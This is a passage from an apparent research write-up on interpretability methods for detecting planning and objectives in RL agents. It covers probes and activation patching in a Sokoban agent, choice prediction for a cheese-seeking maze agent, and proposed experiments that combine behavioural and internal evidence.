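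They also looked for plans by training a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. The best probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, though predicting that the agent will keep going straight would probably do better than random guessing.

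It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes find. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once could change the move, but doing this at the part of the input that describes the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The study's method is a promising way to separate mistaken beliefs from different goals, but the results don't yet show that the agent acts on the decoded map.

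### Tests that combine behaviour and internal evidence

Four kinds of experiment could tell us more, because each changes something specific and then examines both the network's activations and its behaviour.

An agent with a stable objective should return to the same kind of outcome after someone disrupts its plan. Researchers have partly tested this in Sokoban. The network usually returned to a better plan once they stopped editing its activations, but it didn't recover when they started it with most of a longer route already in place. A more thorough test would disrupt the whole plan in many different ways and check whether the new plans always reflect the same ranking of the available routes. It would also need to rule out that the network is just rebuilding its usual route from the picture of the board.

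**Consistent trade-offs.** One could turn the detour example into an experiment by offering the agent the same choice in many layouts. The closest large test used the maze agent that looks for cheese, though nobody has shown that this agent plans. Mini and colleagues predicted its choice between the cheese and the top right corner in about 5,000 mazes, using three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese.

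These predictions were right 82.4% of the time in mazes that the researchers hadn't used to fit them, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would go to the cheese. They eliminated a bit more than a third of the errors. Because straight-line distance has its own effect, the agent's choices don't fit a fixed value for cheese minus a fixed penalty per step. Mini and colleagues see several goals here, but one could also describe a single goal that includes a preference for cheese that looks close. We can't tell from the data which description is right, but either would predict the agent's behaviour better than "it wants cheese".

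In Sokoban, the evidence on trade-offs comes from individual cases. A good experiment would vary the difference in length between two routes and measure how large it must be before the agent reliably takes the shorter one. If that threshold changed with details that don't affect the reward, and the strength of the path activations predicted the changes, we would know that the inconsistency comes from the planner.

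Researchers could keep the planning kernels fixed, change the reward and retrain the rest of the network. For example, they could penalize the agent for crossing marked squares. If it learned to plan around those squares much faster than a network with scrambled planning kernels, that would show that its planner can serve more than one objective. If it didn't learn faster, the original agent could still have a single objective, since that objective might be built into the planner. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report a test like this. The help-mate experiment that p.b. proposed for Leela would be a chess version.

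One test is to remove the planner and see whether the remaining heuristics still favour the same outcomes. If they do, the objective isn't only in the planner. Taufeeque and colleagues ran part of this test when they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, after which the agent solved far fewer levels. But the network could still plan afresh within each step, and the solve rate doesn't show what the agent was trying to do in the levels it failed. It might have kept pushing boxes towards the nearest targets, or wandered around without touching the boxes. Recording which boxes it pushes and where, especially in levels where the obvious push is a mistake, would show which preferences remain without a long-term plan.
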